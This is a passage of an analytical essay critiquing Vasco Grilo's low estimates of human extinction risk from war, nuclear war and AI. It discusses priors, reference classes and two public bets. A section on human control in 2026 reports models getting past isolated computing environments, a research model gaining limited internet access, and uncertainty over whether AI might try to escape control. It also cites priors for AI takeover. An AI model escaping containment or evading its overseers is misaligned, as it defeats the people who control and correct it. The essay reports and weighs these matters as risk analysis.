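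The historical record doesn't show which of them is right. At 0.082% a year, the chance of no such war in 601 years is 61%. At 1% a year it is only 0.24%, which makes Clare's figure very hard to believe for the whole period since 1400. But Clare was talking about the modern world, and at 1% a year the chance of no such war between 1945 and 2023 is 45%.

### A prior of 1 in 15 trillion

Grilo's prior implies one extinction-level war in about 15 trillion years. Clare doubted that the risk was so low, given the war in Ukraine, the tension over Taiwan, 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing bioweapons research. Raising the prior to one in a million would take evidence that is about 16 million times as likely to appear if an extinction-level war is coming as if it is not.

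Grilo answered that people could have listed similar dangers in the past, and that intuition is bad at judging very rare events. He added that the objection applied to best guesses, and that he hadn't intended his prior even as a starting point for formal updates. But he saw "some merit" in using it as a preliminary best guess, and a month later built it into his estimate for nuclear war.

He also argued that his method was so similar to Clare's that a fundamental flaw in one would probably affect both. In that case, he said, people should become more clueless about the risk instead of settling on a tenth of Clare's figure. This is reasonable, but cluelessness doesn't support a tiny estimate. If the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 2.95%, the higher values account for most of the expected risk, which can't be anywhere near 10^-14.

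Another commenter made the same point about nuclear war. If there is a 10% chance that the risk is above 0.001%, the overall probability is at least 0.0001%, even if the risk is otherwise zero. Grilo agreed, but expected his estimate to remain astronomically low. The commenter compared his estimate to those from 2007 models of mortgage-backed securities, which could give a probability of about 10^-200 for defaults that then happened. When a model gives such a low number, nearly all the real risk can come from the model being wrong. If the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war were right, Grilo's model would have missed 99.9998% of the risk, which he thought would be surprising.

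### Asteroids, heights and physical limits

Greenblatt's asteroid test raises a dilemma for Grilo. Either other evidence often justifies enormous increases from such tiny priors, in which case a low prior for war isn't very reassuring, or death records give bad priors for rare disasters.

Grilo replied that a very low answer would be about right for extinction by asteroid. A study by Jean-Marc Salotti had put the extinction risk from asteroids and comets at 2.2*10^-12 for the next century. But Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths, not extinction, and Salotti didn't extrapolate from death records. Salotti's estimate depends on how often comets more than 100 km across might hit the Earth with less than five years' warning. An anonymous reviewer of Grilo's nuclear post guessed that comets over 10 km, which are about 500 times as likely to hit, would have a 20% chance of causing extinction,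 which would make the risk 100 times higher.

Much of the confidence about asteroid risk comes from tracking asteroids, which nobody can do with future wars. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than 1 km across, and the estimated chance that one this large hits Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000.

Linch, a researcher who debated Grilo in July 2024 under Ord's update to *The Precipice*, doubted that historical data alone could support a prior far below 10^-9 a year. Humans have existed for less than a million years, and only about 4 billion species have ever lived. Linch argued that even if none of those species had died out through conflict, the prior couldn't be much lower than 1 in 4 billion. Linch acknowledged that multiplying the number of species by their average lifespan would allow a prior of 10^-15 or 10^-16, but thought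 this prior was much worse, partly because conflict probably has wiped out some species.

Grilo made his comparison with heights in reply to Linch. By the same logic, he argued, a person born in 2024 would have a chance not much below one in a million of growing taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Linch agreed that this was absurd, but his reasons didn't depend on a fitted curve. Muscles couldn't support such a body, there is no oxygen to breathe outside the atmosphere, and even someone who grew two feet a year for 120 years would reach only 240 feet.

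Without these physical limits, a fitted curve is much less reliable. Linch gave the example of male height, using an average of 172 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm. Under a normal distribution, the tallest of the roughly 70 million boys born in a year should reach about 218 cm, and a height of 242 cm is more than a million times less likely. But another commenter pointed out that several people born since 1980 have been taller than 242 cm. Grilo replied that his method would have avoided this mistake because it uses only the extreme end of the data, and the 33rd tallest person on record was 242 cm. He declined to bet at a million to one that nobody born in 2024 would reach that height.

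Linch's main concern was that a small sample can't rule out a modest chance that the model is badly wrong. Even with strong theoretical reasons for a curve's shape, Linch wouldn't give it odds much better than 100 to 1. The remaining 1% is 20 million times the largest weight Grilo could give to the 34th curve, though it isn't a chance of extinction. Grilo eventually agreed that the conflict data don't clearly show whether the annual risk is above or below 10^-9. Linch had tried to build a better model but hadn't found one they were happy with.

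### The two estimates for nuclear war

Grilo did consider physical limits in his work on nuclear war. He noted that the largest first strike by any country could destroy about 65,300 square kilometres, which is less than the area of Portugal and 3.4% of the world's urban area. He therefore based his inside-view estimate of 5.53*10^-10 a year mainly on famine, which could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight.

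The 1.31% annual chance of a nuclear detonation in war came from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050. Grilo estimated the 4.22% chance that this leads to a global food shortage by running a million simulations that varied the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities and other civilian targets, and the amount of soot.

The final step, a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage kills everyone, is much weaker. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which is about a million years. A commenter objected that this is an average over all conditions, and that the calculation should use the risk during a famine. Grilo replied that only a food shortage would put humans in a position like that of a typical mammal species. Luke Oman, who has modelled nuclear winter, had guessed a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of extinction, which is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure, for a case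 with nearly twice as much soot.

Grilo also had to combine conflicting models of soot. The two estimates he derived from the research differ by a factor of 68. He fitted a wide distribution to both rather than taking a median, and his simulation drew from the whole distribution. As a result, the mean amount of soot was 13% above the higher estimate. This method is much closer to what Greenblatt recommended for the war curves.

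*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* quotes the inside-view figure but says in a footnote that Grilo's best guess is lower because of the outside view. He got that best guess, 5.93*10^-12, by taking the geometric mean of the inside-view figure and his war prior. The ordinary mean would be 2.8*10^-10, about half the inside-view figure and 47 times his best guess. His best guess therefore depends on the same disputed choice as the war prior. It also implies that his best guess for war as a whole must be at least 93 times his prior, since nuclear war is one kind of war.

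Many people who worry about nuclear war agree that it probably wouldn't kill everyone directly. ÓhÉigeartaigh is one of them, but thinks a war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also finds Ord's nuclear estimate too high, told Grilo that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war could lead to the release of biological weapons, or leave an authoritarian state in control of powerful AI. Grilo agreed that these possibilities were relevant, but said there had been little research on how likely a permanent dictatorship would be.

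## Species lifetimes, human control and bets

Grilo based his AI estimate on species lifetimes rather than on any of these curves. He explained it in a few sentences in the comments under the bet, where he also wrote that he had "not engaged so much with AI risk". Mammal species usually last about a million years, so he started from an extinction risk of 10^-6 a year. He then guessed that the real risk was about a tenth of that, or 10^-7 a year, because humans currently have tight control of AI development.

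If a species faces the same extinction risk r every year, it lasts 1/r years on average, so an average lifetime of a million years implies a risk of one in a million per year. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives the same rate from the fossil record in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, although published estimates for a single group of animals can differ by a factor of four or more.

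The discount for human control is harder to justify. Mammal species die out because of climate change, disease, competitors and other causes, and human control over AI doesn't prevent causes such as supervolcanoes. The discount makes sense only if 10^-6 is the risk from AI alone, and the lifetimes of mammal species don't show that.

The discount for human control also has a limited effect. If humans lost all control of AI development, Grilo's calculation would give an extinction risk of 10^-6 a year, which is still over 100 times lower than the median AI forecast in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. His estimate is low mainly because it is based on how long mammal species last, so new evidence about human control could raise it by a factor of ten at most. Grilo said he would want to see a detailed quantitative model before accepting a much higher risk. That is a reasonable request,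 but his own estimate isn't based on one either.

### The growth calculation

Colbourn asked Grilo whether he thought powerful AI was almost impossible by the end of 2027, or almost certain not to kill everyone. Grilo guessed a 0.1% chance that gross world product, the output of the world economy, would grow by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance of human extinction if it did. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 10^-7.

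World output normally grows by about 3% a year. Grilo expected bottlenecks to prevent growth anywhere near 30%, and he thought the researcher Tom Davidson's model of how AI could speed up growth didn't capture those bottlenecks well.

Grilo chose the two numbers to match a risk of 10^-7, introducing them as what he would guess "to be consistent with" that figure, so this calculation is not an independent check on the first one. The numbers also cover the period from the date of the bet to the end of 2027, which is about 3.6 years. A risk of 10^-7 a year adds up to 3.6*10^-7 over that time.

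The calculation also leaves out part of the risk. If G is explosive growth and E is extinction, the full formula is:

P(E) = P(G) × P(E given G) + P(no G) × P(E given no G)

Grilo's product leaves out cases where AI kills everyone without first transforming the economy, for example by helping someone make a pathogen. Grilo thinks there is a 99.9% chance of no explosive growth, so adding a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction in that case would double his total.

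Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. His estimate of the chance of extinction given powerful AI was therefore about 9,000 times Grilo's, so they would still have disagreed widely about the risk even if they had agreed on when such AI would arrive.

### Average mammals or displaced species

Colbourn thought the mammal prior was irrelevant because humans had no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years. He suggested that a closer comparison was *Homo sapiens* wiping out the less intelligent hominids and many other species. This comparison also has weaknesses, since it involves only a handful of hominid species and researchers dispute how large a role our ancestors played in their disappearance.

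Grilo replied that extinction risk may not have increased in the last century, citing his estimate for nuclear war, which is far below the mammal extinction rate. But that estimate relies partly on his disputed war prior, and a low risk from nuclear weapons is little evidence about the risk from AI. Colbourn agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone but doubted the risk was quite so low. He worried about superintelligent AI because it would be far more powerful than anything else.

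Grilo himself had given a reason to prefer something like Colbourn's comparison. In his answer about deaths from cars and machines, he called advanced AI "much more analogous to a new species", and he worried most that it might outcompete humans. He added that this wouldn't necessarily be bad, because he wants to maximise total welfare and humans may not be the most efficient way to do that. But this view doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

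This is hard to reconcile with a prior based on the average mammal species. Most mammal species spend most of their existence without meeting a much more capable competitor, so their average lifetime mainly reflects years without one. If AI resembles a new species, the prior should come from species that did meet such a competitor. Grilo could reply that no AI that capable existed in 2024, so one should multiply the chance that it arrives by the chance that it then kills everyone. That method would be better, but mammal lifetimes don't provide either probability.

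In the post that Grilo quoted in his answer about machines, Steinhardt writes that about 34% of mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% at the usual rate. The scientific review that Steinhardt follows concludes that humans were the main cause in many parts of the world and that climate change contributed. A loss of 34% spread evenly over 40,000 years is an extinction risk of 1 − 0.66^(1/40,000), or about 10^-5 a year. This is ten times Grilo's starting point and would fall to 10^-6 after his discount for control.

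Even this risk is low, partly because human hunters could take thousands of years to eliminate a species. AI could act much faster. Steinhardt considered measuring time in doublings of world output instead of years. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries, so by this measure a risk that once took centuries to build up could now build up in decades. Steinhardt didn't see such an acceleration in the record of human catastrophes, but thought the question needed more study.

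Steinhardt also explains why most predators don't wipe out their prey. The prey evolve defences, and the predators starve when prey become scarce. A newcomer is most dangerous when its victims have had no time to adapt and it doesn't depend on them to survive. Humans met both conditions because they spread quickly, ate many kinds of food, used tools and worked together. Steinhardt thinks AI has some of the same advantages, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in much larger groups than people can.

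The condition about dependence supports Grilo's case, at least for now. AI still needs people to make chips and run power stations, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably soon stop working. That protection would disappear if robots could do those jobs. Steinhardt also cites a study in which more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out during the same extinctions. This is encouraging for humans, but it doesn't show how they would fare against something more intelligent than themselves.

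### Other reference classes for AI

Grilo told Colbourn that he liked the work of Zach Freitas-Groff, who in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. Depending on how one combines them, they give a prior for extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. These are the estimates for individual classes over fifty years:

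| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2.1*10^-10 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
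| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |

Only the last class, which includes asteroids, supernovas and biological attacks, gives a result close to Grilo's. Its mean is about 1.1*10^-6 a year, almost the same as the mammal rate, and its geometric mean is lower, at about 7*10^-8 a year. So Grilo's figure is reasonable if AI is like an asteroid. But Freitas-Groff argues that AI can act on goals, which probably makes it more dangerous than an accident.

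The estimate for inventions depends heavily on the starting assumption and on which past inventions count as threatening, which Freitas-Groff acknowledges is subjective. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, under which the chance that the next invention causes extinction, after n that didn't, is 0.5/(n + 1). This gives 0.61% with 81 harmless inventions and about 6% with seven. The figure for existing AI systems is even weaker, because it extrapolates from incident reports using distributions that Freitas-Groff calls a poor fit.

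The lowest combined prior, 1 in 10,000 by 2070, is about 2*10^-6 a year, roughly 20 times Grilo's estimate. But the fifty-year figures are for the period after superhuman AI arrives, so someone who expects a long wait should reduce them. Grilo also assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction if explosive growth occurs. If he had used the 4% average, his growth calculation would have given 4*10^-5, which is 400 times his result.

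Freitas-Groff found much higher priors, from 5% to 60%, for AI taking over resources that humans now control. This fits Grilo's view that extinction is much less likely than other bad outcomes, but it doesn't fit an extinction probability anywhere near 10^-7.

### Human control in 2026

Grilo was judging human control as it stood in 2024, but his estimate covers ten years, so control would have to last until 2034. Evidence from 2026 supports his view of the current level of risk more than his explanation for it.

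In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in July 2026. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied entirely on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

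If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will probably rise as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's experience is mixed evidence on how tightly humans control AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stronger safeguards the company has since introduced, including closer monitoring. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20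 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI clearly has some control over its models, since it can stop them and add safeguards, but "tight" overstates that control because the models have already got past earlier barriers.

Also, no one can yet measure this control well enough to turn it into a factor of ten. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI treats safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as a goal, and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months. This uncertainty is a problem for any precise estimate,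 high or low, but it is worse for Grilo's because such a low number requires much more confidence.

Newer forecasts affect his growth calculation instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They also think companies are not on track to align such a system, which is relevant to the control premise.

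Tadepalli (2026) disputes the forecast in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli points out that METR's estimate concerns AI research and doesn't show whether automating this research would lead to superhuman ability elsewhere. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly. Grilo makes a similar argument about bottlenecks, which METR's evidence doesn't settle.

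Even if the AI Futures Project is right, world output may not grow by 30% in 2027, because factories and power stations take time to build. Grilo's 0.1% could therefore forecast growth well and still be a bad guide to whether dangerous AI is coming. Someone who accepted the new forecasts would need a much higher number for the arrival of such AI, and the estimate of extinction risk would then depend mostly on Grilo's unsupported 0.01% chance that it kills everyone.

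### The bet with Colbourn

In June 2024 Grilo gave 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development and that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay 20,000 euros, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028. When Grilo made the bet, he planned to choose The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

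Ignoring interest, Colbourn breaks even if the probability of doom by the end of 2027 is 50%, since 20,000 × (1 − 0.5) = 10,000. His own estimate was slightly lower, so he expected to lose a little money, but he thought 10,000 euros for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than 20,000 in 2028.

Grilo compared the bet with investing the money at 5% a year after inflation, which would turn 10,000 euros into about 12,000. He therefore needed to receive at least 60% of the payment on average, and he expected about 90%. Someone who put the chance of extinction by 2027 at 20% could also have made money on his side of the bet. Accepting it shows that Grilo disagreed with Colbourn, but not that he thought the risk was as low as 10^-7.

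In a comment under the bet post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000 euros, donated it and repaid about 15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise and he could lose his collateral. He also expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived.

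Colbourn bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger from AI. One critic thought this made the bet less informative, because people could mistake money spent on publicity for an honest statement of odds. Colbourn would have preferred an opponent who dismissed AI risk entirely, since an opponent from the EA community already shared many of his concerns.

The bet is also hard to enforce. Someone who expects the world to end has a reason to spend everything first, and could even justify not paying by using the money to fund more work against extinction. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured against his house probably wouldn't be enforceable, so he relied on his reputation. Grilo trusted him to pay, partly because his motives were altruistic.

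The result will provide very little evidence about Grilo's estimate. If the annual risk is 10^-7, the chance of surviving the 3.6 years is almost exactly 100%. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99^3.6, or 96.4%. Survival favours Grilo's figure by only about 1.04 to 1, which would move someone who began at 50:50 to about 51:49. Survival is stronger evidence against Colbourn's view, because it favours either of those low risks over a 50% chance of doom by about 2 to 1.

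### The bet with Manheim

Grilo's second bet is on US unemployment, which people can observe whoever wins. Under the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice if the unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. Grilo expects to gain as long as he thinks the chance of such high unemployment is below one in three. The rate in 2024 was 4%.

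Unemployment is an imperfect measure of AI progress, though, because a recession could push it above 8% even if AI played no part. Manheim had fairly short AI timelines but was also pessimistic about the US economy. High unemployment would also be weak evidence about extinction. Manheim considered the bet close to fair, but another commenter objected that people should bet where they expect a large gain, because otherwise little can be inferred about their beliefs from the odds.

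Both bets are still open and are due to be settled in January 2028. As of August 2026, the post on the Colbourn bet showed no early settlement or change of terms.

Under the Manheim post, the commenter Thomas Kwa suggested some questions closer to the real disagreement. One was whether world energy consumption would grow by 25% in a single year before 2035, a sign of the explosive growth that Grilo doubts. Kwa put the chance at 25% or more. Grilo offered to bet $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000 that it wouldn't happen. Kwa thought the odds were favourable but didn't want to bet that much. Grilo then offered the same terms to Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project.
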